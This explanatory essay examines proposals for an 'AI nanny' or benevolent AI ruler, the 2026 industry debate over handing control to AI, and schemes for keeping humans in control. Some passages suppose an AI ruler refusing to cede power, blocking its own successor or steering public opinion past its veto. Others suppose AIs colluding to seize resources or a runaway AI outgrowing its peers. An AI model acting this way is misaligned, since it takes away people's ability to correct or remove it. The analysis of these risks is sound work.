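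A governing AI would escape this dilemma. It would not age, so it would need no successor, and if it ruled the whole world there would be no outside world to learn from. Caplan warned most against technology that helps solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government, and a governing AI would bring both. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have had no disloyal generals and no Khrushchev to denounce Stalin after his death.

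Caplan's argument is about how long a bad regime could last, and it has little bearing on how likely a governing AI is to be bad. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he called the scenario worth thinking about but said readers who feared for their own futures were taking him too seriously.

### Who would end the nanny's term?

Goertzel's safeguard against permanent rule is the 200-year term. Term limits work for presidents because judges, soldiers and officials can refuse to obey one who stays too long. Nobody would have that power over the nanny, so only its own goals could make it step down. An AI that had misread those goals might also misread the deadline.

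The nanny would also have to let somebody build its replacement. It must hand over to a more intelligent AI, but it must also prevent any technology that threatens its other goals, and a more intelligent AI is the most obvious such threat. If it applied the second instruction strictly, there would be no successor when its term ended. If it let people build one, it would have to supervise an AI more intelligent than itself before anyone had decided to trust that AI.

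People could avoid this problem by doing only theoretical work until the last few years, but they might then learn slowly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects AI safety research to advance fastest just after an AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, back at its earlier pace for several years, and then very slow. If he is right, a nanny that forbade anyone to build its successor would delay the most useful research for almost two centuries. Better chips and methods would also accumulate unused during a long ban, and Bostrom warns that AI might advance explosively when the ban ends.

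Goertzel left open who would choose the successor. If the nanny chose, it could pass its misunderstandings on to a machine that was even harder to restrain. If people chose, they would need institutions that had stayed independent and competent through two hundred years of supervision, during which the nanny would have made the most important decisions about technology.

Temporary rule could also become permanent through repeated renewal. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that kept doubling its terms would pass 200 years during its fifth. It could do this without planning to rule forever, as long as it had a good reason for each extension. Goertzel thought a renewed term for the nanny might come with a more sophisticated condition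 for giving up control. He suggested that either humans or the nanny might think of that condition, so the nanny could help write the rules for its own departure.

When asked what would happen after the 200 years, Goertzel answered, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point". He hoped to make several copies of himself, some of which would stay much as he was while others merged with powerful AI minds. He wanted people who preferred to remain ordinary humans to be free to do so. He thought that two centuries of protected research would teach people far more about what was possible than anyone knows now. This is a good reason to wait before making an irreversible choice, although installing the nanny would also be irreversible.

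Another critic asked what would happen if researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years. Goertzel accepted that people would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience. But his specification requires the nanny to cede control *within* 200 years, which would let it hand over control early. The nanny would have to judge whether the new superintelligence was safe, and people could not make it hand over control if they disagreed.

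Goertzel had no answer beyond "Oops" if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch. He admitted that the nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to keep an open mind, and then fail to correct its other mistakes. An off switch that humans controlled would be a better remedy, but it would make the nanny a tool of human government.

### The odds of getting through 200 years

Let q be the chance in any year that the nanny fails in a way nobody can reverse. If q stays constant, the chance of getting through the whole term without such a failure is

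(1 − q)²⁰⁰.

| Yearly chance of irreversible failure | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 99.8 percent | 99.5 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 98 percent | 95 percent | 82 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 90 percent | 78 percent | 37 percent |
| 1 percent | 82 percent | 61 percent | 13 percent |

A machine with a 99 percent chance of getting through each year without failing would probably fail before its 200-year term ended. If people relaunched it for a second term, even a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would leave only a 67 percent chance of it completing both terms.

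The yearly risk, q, depends on how often the nanny makes serious mistakes and how many of them somebody can correct. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance each year of making a potentially disastrous mistake, or about one every 20 years. If people can persuade it to correct 98 percent of such mistakes, q is 0.1 percent. If they can persuade it to correct only 80 percent, q is 1 percent, and the chance of getting through the term falls from 82 to 13 percent. So it matters a great deal that a singleton lacks the protections Bostrom describes.

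These odds are worth accepting only if they are better than the odds without a nanny. Let r be the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe in a world without one, and let f be the chance that the nanny goes fatally wrong at its launch. Over the same 200 years, the nanny improves humanity's chances if

(1 − f) × (1 − q)²⁰⁰ > (1 − r)²⁰⁰.

If r, the yearly risk of catastrophe under human government, is 0.5 percent, humanity has a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for two centuries. A nanny with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would then be worth launching if its chance of failing at the start was below 55 percent. Someone who expects many small groups to gain the means to cause a catastrophe will put r much higher, and could reasonably accept a very risky nanny.

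But the dangerous period without a nanny may be much shorter than 200 years. If people could build a safe superintelligence in 20 years, at a risk of 1 percent a year until then, they would have an 82 percent chance of getting that far. They would have about the same chance of getting through 200 years under a nanny at a tenth of the yearly risk, because they would face that risk for ten times as long.

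The comparison also has to include the superintelligence launched after the nanny's term ends. Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would have a 50 percent chance of turning out well, and that two centuries of research would raise this to 90 percent. If the nanny's own launch went perfectly and its risk of failing were 0.1 percent a year, the whole plan would succeed 74 percent of the time. At 0.3 percent a year it would succeed 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than launching the superintelligence at once. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of a machine that does not exist to within a factor of three, so this calculation is not enough to decide whether to build a nanny, but it is a reason to give any nanny a short term or one that can end early.

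### The cost of waiting

Even if the nanny never failed, people would go without whatever a superintelligence could have given them. Bostrom argues that this loss could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. It might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon anyway.

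In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch is then worthwhile for any x below about 97 percent. The result is so extreme partly because the model treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one, and many people would refuse to bet their lives on those terms. It also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is usually somewhere between nothing and a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

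Goertzel answered that people would not die while they waited, because the nanny would be helping to abolish disease and involuntary death. The strength of this answer depends on how quickly the nanny succeeds. About 62 million people die each year, which at the present rate would add up to more than 12 billion deaths over 200 years. If the nanny cut the death rate by 90 percent after five years, the total would fall to about 1.5 billion. That is an enormous improvement, but waiting would still do great harm if a safe superintelligence could have prevented most of those deaths.

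Bostrom tests a similar possibility, in which death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before anyone launches a superintelligence. Longer delays then make sense, but usually not dramatically longer. Much of this depends on how heavily people discount future benefits. At 3 percent a year, a benefit that arrives 180 years late is worth about half a percent of what it would be worth now, and at 1.5 percent it is worth nearly 7 percent. Even if people stopped dying altogether, Bostrom thinks it could be best to launch without an extremely long delay, provided that life afterwards would be much better, people discounted the future somewhat and safety research kept making progress.

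Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy. They also include only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count as well, even a very long delay can be best when it lowers the risk of losing that future altogether.

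If we count future generations, 200 years of waiting seems a small loss, since civilization might last for millions of years. But a permanent mistake by the nanny also becomes far more harmful, because all of those generations would have to live with it.

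## Would rule by a benevolent AI be legitimate, and do people want it?

Suppose the AI nanny never fails. It understands its instructions, wants what is good for people and governs better than any human could. Critics could still object that it has no right to rule. Philosophers call this right legitimacy, and they have argued over whether wisdom confers it since Plato proposed in the *Republic* that philosophers should be kings.

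### The case for a benevolent AI

A competent AI would make better decisions than voters and politicians. Most voters have little time to study tariffs or epidemics, and politicians have to think about the next election. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence.

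Defenders of democracy often reply that a crowd can be wiser than its members. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle in 1785. By the same principle, if a shared prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. An AI without the prejudice would help most on these questions.

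An AI would also have no relatives to employ, no home region to favour and no career to protect. James Madison wrote in 1788 that government would need no controls "if angels were to govern men", and supporters of AI rule hope to build such a ruler.

They can add that many people's present rulers are much worse. According to the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish group that rates countries on democracy, 72 percent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. These people have little self-government to lose. People in democracies might lose theirs anyway if a small group used AI to seize power, and anyone who expects this has a strong reason to prefer a benevolent AI.

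*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people in the industry think refusing to hand over control to an AI becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

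This comparison works where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so researchers can count crashes to see who drives better. But people disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, or how much the living owe to later generations, and results can't settle those disagreements. Also, a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination.

### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

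In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the argument for rule by the wise, or "epistocracy", into three steps: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better which these are, and so those people should rule. Estlund accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that an operation is necessary, but this does not entitle her to operate on a patient who refuses. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who is wise.

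A supporter of AI rule could answer that this disagreement would fade because people could test an AI for decades, which nobody ever did with Plato's philosophers. If it kept predicting the effects of laws better than every human expert, denying its skill might become unreasonable. This is a good answer to doubts about the AI's predictions, but it doesn't resolve the disagreements about values.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a theory more favorable to AI rule. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. A good enough AI could pass this test on many subjects. But Raz also recognizes that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. For example, few people would want an AI to choose their spouse,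 even if it might choose better than they would. Much of the dispute is about whether governing a society is one of these matters, or whether, as with driving a car, it is more important to get it right.

John Danaher applied Estlund's objection to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which computer algorithms structure or make the decisions. He worries that even good decisions may lack legitimacy if the people they affect cannot understand them or take part in making them. One response is to keep algorithms out of government, but people would then lose their benefits. Another is to keep people involved, by having them review the algorithms' decisions or by improving human minds with technology. Danaher doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

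A benevolent AI could help citizens understand its decisions by discussing any of them with anyone for as long as they liked, which no minister has ever done. But an explanation simple enough for a citizen to follow might leave out most of the AI's real reasons, and a citizen who understood a decision and still rejected it could do nothing about it.

### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, so Pettit does not regard him as free. On this view a benevolent AI would dominate people even if it never gave an order that anyone disliked.

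Even a perfectly reliable AI would form judgments about what was good for people and enforce them, and people would have no say in those judgments. Someone could reply that such an AI, unlike a master who might change his mind tomorrow, would be more like gravity, which also limits what people can do and which nobody calls a tyrant. But gravity's limits don't come from a judgment about how people should live.

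John Stuart Mill imagined an all-seeing and well-meaning despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), and objected that such a ruler would produce "a mentally passive people". He argued that people learn to think about public affairs by taking part in them, and stop thinking about what they can't affect. This is a problem for Goertzel, because he wanted people to spend the nanny's term working out what sort of successor they wanted. His supporters could point to his picture of small city-states of like-minded people, where citizens would still run their own schools and courts. But those citizens would get no practice in the largest decisions, such as choosing a new ruler for the world.

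One objection to an AI "nanny", suggested by the name, is that it would treat adults as children. Immanuel Kant called a government that does this the greatest despotism imaginable. Alexis de Tocqueville described a mild state, providing for every need, that democracies might one day create. Unlike parents, who prepare children for adulthood, he wrote, this state would keep its citizens in childhood forever.

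Adults have the right to run their own lives because they can understand their situation and form their own plans. A person of average intelligence therefore has the same right as a genius. A defender of AI rule might say that people would be like children next to a machine as far above them as they are above apes, but the existence of a cleverer machine would not take away anyone's ability to understand and plan.

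Colonial governments also claimed to rule people for their own good, and sometimes they built better roads and hospitals. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, ran a newspaper with the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". This history shows that many people value self-government enough to take risks for it. It also gives people reason to distrust anyone who claims to be benevolent, but that reason does not apply to an AI that everybody knows to be good.

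Supporters of AI rule can argue that an ordinary citizen would lose little influence. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a voter in the 2008 American presidential election had on average a one in 60 million chance of deciding it. Giving up such a small chance in return for a cure for cancer looks like an excellent bargain. Opponents usually reply that votes are valuable because they give citizens equal standing and let them together remove a government that none of them could remove alone, rather than because of the influence each person has.

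No one could remove Goertzel's nanny, and threatening it would not help much. Voters can influence politicians partly because politicians want to keep their jobs. An AI without ambition would have no such wish, so the lack of ambition that makes it attractive as a ruler also removes one of the main ways people hold rulers to account. This does no practical harm if the AI is perfect, but people would have to take its perfection on trust.

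### Goertzel's majority rule

Goertzel gave the public a kind of veto by proposing that the nanny be inhibited from acts that a strong majority would oppose. This would protect against the worst misreadings of its other goals. For example, the nanny could not end disease by killing everyone, or make people content by drugging the water supply, because nearly everybody would object.

The rule protects minorities much less. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the nanny could do something that 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people opposed. If ten measures each harmed a different tenth of humanity and only the victims objected, about 10 percent of people would oppose each measure, so the nanny could take all ten and harm everybody.

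The inhibition might stop the nanny from protecting a minority. The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws against interracial marriage in 1967, and a year later Gallup found that 73 percent of Americans disapproved of such marriages. Some of them may have opposed a ban, but a court that had to follow Goertzel's rule might well have left the laws in place. Democracies deal with this by giving everyone rights that majorities cannot easily remove. Goertzel's list of goals contains no such rights, and if someone added them, the nanny would be the only judge of what they meant.

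The veto is also hypothetical. The nanny would predict what people would think if they knew its plans, rather than let them vote. Even when people are actually asked, their answers can depend on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five recent surveys about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. If Pew had offered no middle answer and those 37 percent had split evenly, about 70 percent would have been more concerned than excited. With a veto threshold of two-thirds, the nanny could proceed on the first wording but not on the second, and it would choose the wording itself.

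A nanny that dealt with everyone every day could also change what people think. If 70 percent of people opposed a plan, it would need to persuade only one opponent in twenty to bring opposition below two-thirds. Honest persuasion is a normal part of politics, and a wise ruler might persuade people by being right. But unlike human politicians, the nanny would have no rival of similar ability to answer it.

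Goertzel could require the nanny to go by what people would have thought without its influence. That might work for a few years, but after a century almost everyone would have grown up under the nanny, and nobody could say what they would have believed otherwise. Using the opinions that people held at the launch would let the views of people who had since died override those of the living.

### An AI with only a few powers

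The objections become weaker if the AI does less. Political philosophers call a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud a "night-watchman state". An AI night watchman might prevent engineered plagues and rival superintelligences but leave taxes, schools and courts to elected governments. Yudkowsky's Sysop was close to this, but Goertzel's nanny was not, because it would also help to abolish disease and scarcity.

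Such an AI would mostly avoid the charge of paternalism. Mill thought that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to others, but not for that adult's own good. Stopping someone from releasing a plague clearly prevents harm to others. People would also still govern themselves in most ways, so they need not become passive.

Pettit's objection still applies, because someone has to decide where the protective tasks end. A watchman that looks for engineered plagues has to decide which work in biology is dangerous, and one that prevents rival AIs has to decide what software people may write. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, preventing rivals could by itself give the watchman authority over most industries. If it made these decisions itself and nobody could overrule it, its duties would stay modest only as long as it chose to interpret them narrowly.

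Democracies already give some powers to unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates and constitutional courts strike down laws, and most citizens accept this. But legislatures can change a central bank's mandate, and voters can amend a constitution, even if it takes a long time. A narrow AI that people could reprogram in the same way would be about as legitimate as a central bank, and it would also be an instrument of human government.

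People might instead agree to limit their own freedom, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A worldwide vote to install a watchman for a fixed term would justify its authority much better than a surprise launch would. The vote would not bind everyone equally, because some people would vote against the watchman and others would not yet have been born. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables in 1789 that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that. The nanny's 200-year term would be more than ten times as long. If it abolished involuntary death, many of those who had agreed to it might still be alive at the end, but they would share the world with billions who had never had a choice.

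### Who supports a handover?

These questions became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. He urged his audience to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people in the industry share the view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), where Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

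*Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) drew wider attention to the idea of rule by a benevolent AI. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regarded it as one of the better possible futures. One of them, who was building AI at a large company, told her that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo writes that after a handover, people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilization. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

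Teslo distinguishes supporters of handover from a smaller group who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us. She found few concrete accounts of what a handover would involve. Two are *AI 2040* and an essay by the influential blogger Scott Alexander, which describes several forms of AI rule. *AI*, a newsletter post on the dispute (Parekh, 2026), lists five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments. An AI of that kind would presumably leave politics to people most of the time but keep the power to overrule them.

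As Teslo reads him, Alexander prefers the last form. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. Even if someone could, it is unclear who "we" refers to in such proposals, because a few thousand researchers might be satisfied with the AI while billions of other people had never heard of the test.

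It is hard to tell how many people agree with Alexander. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover is a mainstream idea in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has considerable influence in AI safety and at Anthropic. He repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover and that the share is even higher inside the AI companies.

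This figure seems to be an impression from her conversations in San Francisco rather than a survey result. Even if she had spoken to 40 randomly chosen people in AI safety and 35 percent had agreed with handover, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent, and the people a newcomer happens to meet are not a random sample. The word "supports" is also ambiguous, because it could include people who expect a handover without wanting one. The man who told Teslo he saw no other option held this attitude, and Ball thinks it is the usual one.

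### Anthropic's position

On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

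Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it finish a task on its own, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

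That distinction explains most of the remarks Mills collected. A patient who lets an AI run an operating theatre has not given up self-government. The essay on the economy is harder to explain this way, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered it only as one possible future, and said the AI's decisions might derive from human values. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

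The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) concludes that the denial matches everything else Amodei has said in public, and notes that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has rejected the silent consensus. Both writers could be right, since Amodei may sincerely oppose a handover while some of his colleagues favour one.

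Anthropic has also published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it tries to train into its models. The January 2026 version tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have historically required. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it through a fair process, whether it is still subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic adds that giving AIs power that people cannot take back would be a much bigger step than letting them do more work, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

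An AI that followed Anthropic's constitution should refuse to become a nanny for a single company. It should probably refuse even if most governments asked it openly, because no court or election could check a nanny once it was in power. But the constitution is weaker than a law, because Anthropic can rewrite it and training does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

### OpenAI's position

In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". At the end of the month, he and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which commits the company to keeping humans in control and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

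*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI companies would agree on a series of limits, which they could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI has not said where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

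If companies kept to such limits, the question of a benevolent ruler might not arise for some time, because no AI would be intelligent enough to rule people. But the promise is vague about who "people" are. OpenAI says that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and has not said how society would decide. If a few companies agreed on a limit, that would be a form of human governance, but very few humans would take part in it.

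The companies also compete for customers and political support, so they have a stake in what they say. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for using phrases such as "human control and agency" while building much the same products as Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also spoken against a handover, but Mills found AI executives outside Anthropic publicly divided. Elon Musk, for example, expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks the companies have a problem with consent whatever their leaders say about one another. "No one voted for this", he writes of their race to build machines that can replace people.

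### What the public thinks

Most Americans do not want an AI to govern them. The best recent evidence comes from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published these results on 28 November, with the questions in summary form:

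| Opinion | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68 percent |
| Have a negative view of a future run by AI | 67 percent |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59 percent |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58 percent |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45 percent |

With a sample this size, chance alone could change each figure by about two percentage points. The gap between the second and third rows is wider than that, although the two questions are about nearly the same thing, so wording seems to matter here too. The poll is still useful because it concerns AI that works as its makers hope. Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI "gone right" as well as AI gone wrong. However, some respondents may not have believed that an AI ruler would be benevolent, in which case they were still answering a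 question about risk.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that about eight in ten American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, consider it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. This question was about government priorities, and a person could consider human control important and still want an AI to advise ministers or decide small claims in court. The same poll found little trust in the people who would be in control. Few people thought that either major party was better at handling AI, and 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was doing it.

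That distrust may explain why AI has sometimes done better in polls that compare it with politicians. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about giving some of their national parliamentarians' seats to an AI. In Europe 51 percent were in favour, as were 75 percent in China, while 60 percent of Americans were against. This was before ChatGPT existed, and people may have had a much vaguer idea of what an AI was. The AI would also not have the final say, since the human members could outvote it or abolish its seats.

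Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, so their opinions could not settle whether the world consents to a nanny. But suppose everyone else agreed with them, and a strong majority again means two-thirds. Goertzel's nanny would then have to apply its inhibition to its own rule. The 67 percent who opposed a future run by AI would be just enough to forbid it to govern, but the 59 percent who opposed living in a world run by superintelligent AI would not.

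## Could people keep governing once AIs far surpass them?

Most Americans want people to make the major decisions, but that may be hard to arrange once AIs are far more capable than the people supervising them. If several companies built superintelligence and nobody put a single AI in charge, people would still govern, at least on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that this could last. In December 2026 he wrote that every plan he knows of is a handover to AI, something at least as bad, or a decision not to build superintelligence. He thinks the alternatives people have suggested are all either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

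His claim covers only the plans he has heard of, so one good plan would refute it, and he says he would welcome one. Such a plan would have to let people overrule the AIs in practice as well as in law, and survive competition from companies and states that gave their AIs more freedom.

Mowshowitz discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His plan would work only with a cap on how fast AI improves, and he has found no good method for choosing or enforcing one.

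The cap Barak wants could give researchers time to learn how to monitor each new generation of AI. Suppose that takes them six months. If a generation arrives every year, they can keep up, but if one arrives every three months, they will be four generations behind after two years. However, a cap that applied to every developer would need much the same inspectors as a ban on superintelligence, so Barak's plan is closer to Mowshowitz's last option than it first appears.

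### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a novelist who trained as a physicist, thinks the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people is competition with others of similar power. Lawyers expose the tricks of opposing lawyers, for example, and scientists attack one another's results. He calls this reciprocal accountability. In his 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposed applying it to AIs, because soon only other AIs would be quick enough to catch them cheating. Brin (2026) repeated the proposal in January as an alternative to regulation, off switches and attempts to teach machines ethics. An essay published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies, traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988).

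People cannot hold an AI responsible if it can split into a thousand copies and vanish. Brin would therefore require every powerful AI to be an individual with a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a part of the program that stays in one computer. Customers and other AIs could contact the kernel to check which AI they were dealing with, and could refuse to do business with an AI that had no kernel. A weaker AI would need a stronger one to vouch for it. An AI that exposed wrongdoing might earn more memory or processing power.

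This scheme is attractive mainly because the watchers improve along with the AIs they watch, so it might still work when people could no longer follow what was happening. Brin also hopes AIs would accept it because it could lead to citizenship, since no democracy could give votes to a program that copies itself at will. But if AIs could vote, people would have the final say only while they outnumbered the AIs.

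Brin admits that he doesn't know whether the idea will work, and he declines to say how the courts would operate, which is a serious gap. A client who knows no law can rely on a lawyer partly because the judge understands both sides. If people couldn't follow a dispute between two AIs, another AI would have to judge it and would make the final decision.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a possible way around this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs argue in front of a human, and each attacks the weakest step in the other's case until they disagree about something small enough for the human to check. If telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one, a weak judge can supervise much stronger debaters. Debate is more promising for deciding whether a bridge will hold than for deciding how much liberty to give up for safety, because the question about liberty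 may never come down to a step that anyone can check.

### Would the AIs report each other?

AIs might do better by conspiring than by informing on one another. Suppose ten AIs plot to seize resources worth 1,000 units and share them equally. If the plot has a 50 percent chance of success and they lose nothing by failing, each can expect to gain 50 units, so people would have to offer an informer more than that. As AIs came to run more of the economy, they would be able to seize more, while people would have less to offer informers.

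On the other hand, a plot can fail if a single member reports it. If each of the ten independently has a 20 percent chance of doing so, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. If they are copies of one model and all make the same choice, the chance is only 20 percent. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, on Brin's website, therefore calls for a diversity of types, designs and minds. The leading models of 2026 are probably less diverse than that, because their makers use similar methods and train them on much of the same text.

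Turchin and colleagues describe a broader version of this idea, called a "net of AIs". It would work somewhat like an immune system, with many AIs that together are much more capable than any one that goes wrong. The AIs would have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not determine the whole outcome, as it could under a nanny. The AIs would also need a peaceful way to settle conflicts and a shared police force to guard against AIs that improved themselves without limit.

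Turchin and colleagues are unsure whether such a net would be stable, since it could collapse into war or a dictatorship by one member. Suppose 20 AIs start out equally capable, and one starts doubling its ability every month while the others take two months. If abilities simply add up, it will surpass the other 19 combined in about eight and a half months. Starting with 40 AIs would delay this by only about two months. A larger net therefore gives people little extra time if they do not notice a runaway member early. A rogue AI might also do terrible damage without outgrowing the others, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

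Even if the net held together, people might not be in charge of it. Turchin and colleagues call it a "Multipolar Singleton" because constant bargaining among the AIs would coordinate the whole world. If the AIs also made the final decisions, people would have handed control to many AIs, so Mowshowitz's dilemma would remain.

People might still benefit from the rivalry, as weaker parties sometimes have. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept much of their independence in the early eighteenth century by playing Britain and France off against each other. Their position weakened greatly after France gave up its mainland North American territories in the 1760s. The Haudenosaunee had also been useful as allies and trading partners, and people might not be useful to superintelligent AIs in those ways.

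The AIs could also compete honestly for things that are no use to anyone. Rivalry between companies benefits people mainly because people are the customers. Turchin and colleagues mention Scott Alexander's worry about an "ascending economy", in which market agents destroy human values by pursuing growth. For example, an AI-run mine might sell metal to an AI-run robot factory, which sells its robots back to the mine. Both could grow enormously and keep every contract without making anything people wanted. AIs that held each other to the rules would not prevent this, because neither company would be breaking any.

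### Superintelligence without an agent

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed avoiding powerful agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of specialized systems that together could do anything a superintelligence could. To develop a drug, one service might search for promising molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan the trials. Each would complete a limited task and stop, and none would have plans for the world. People would choose the drug's purpose and decide at each stage whether to continue.

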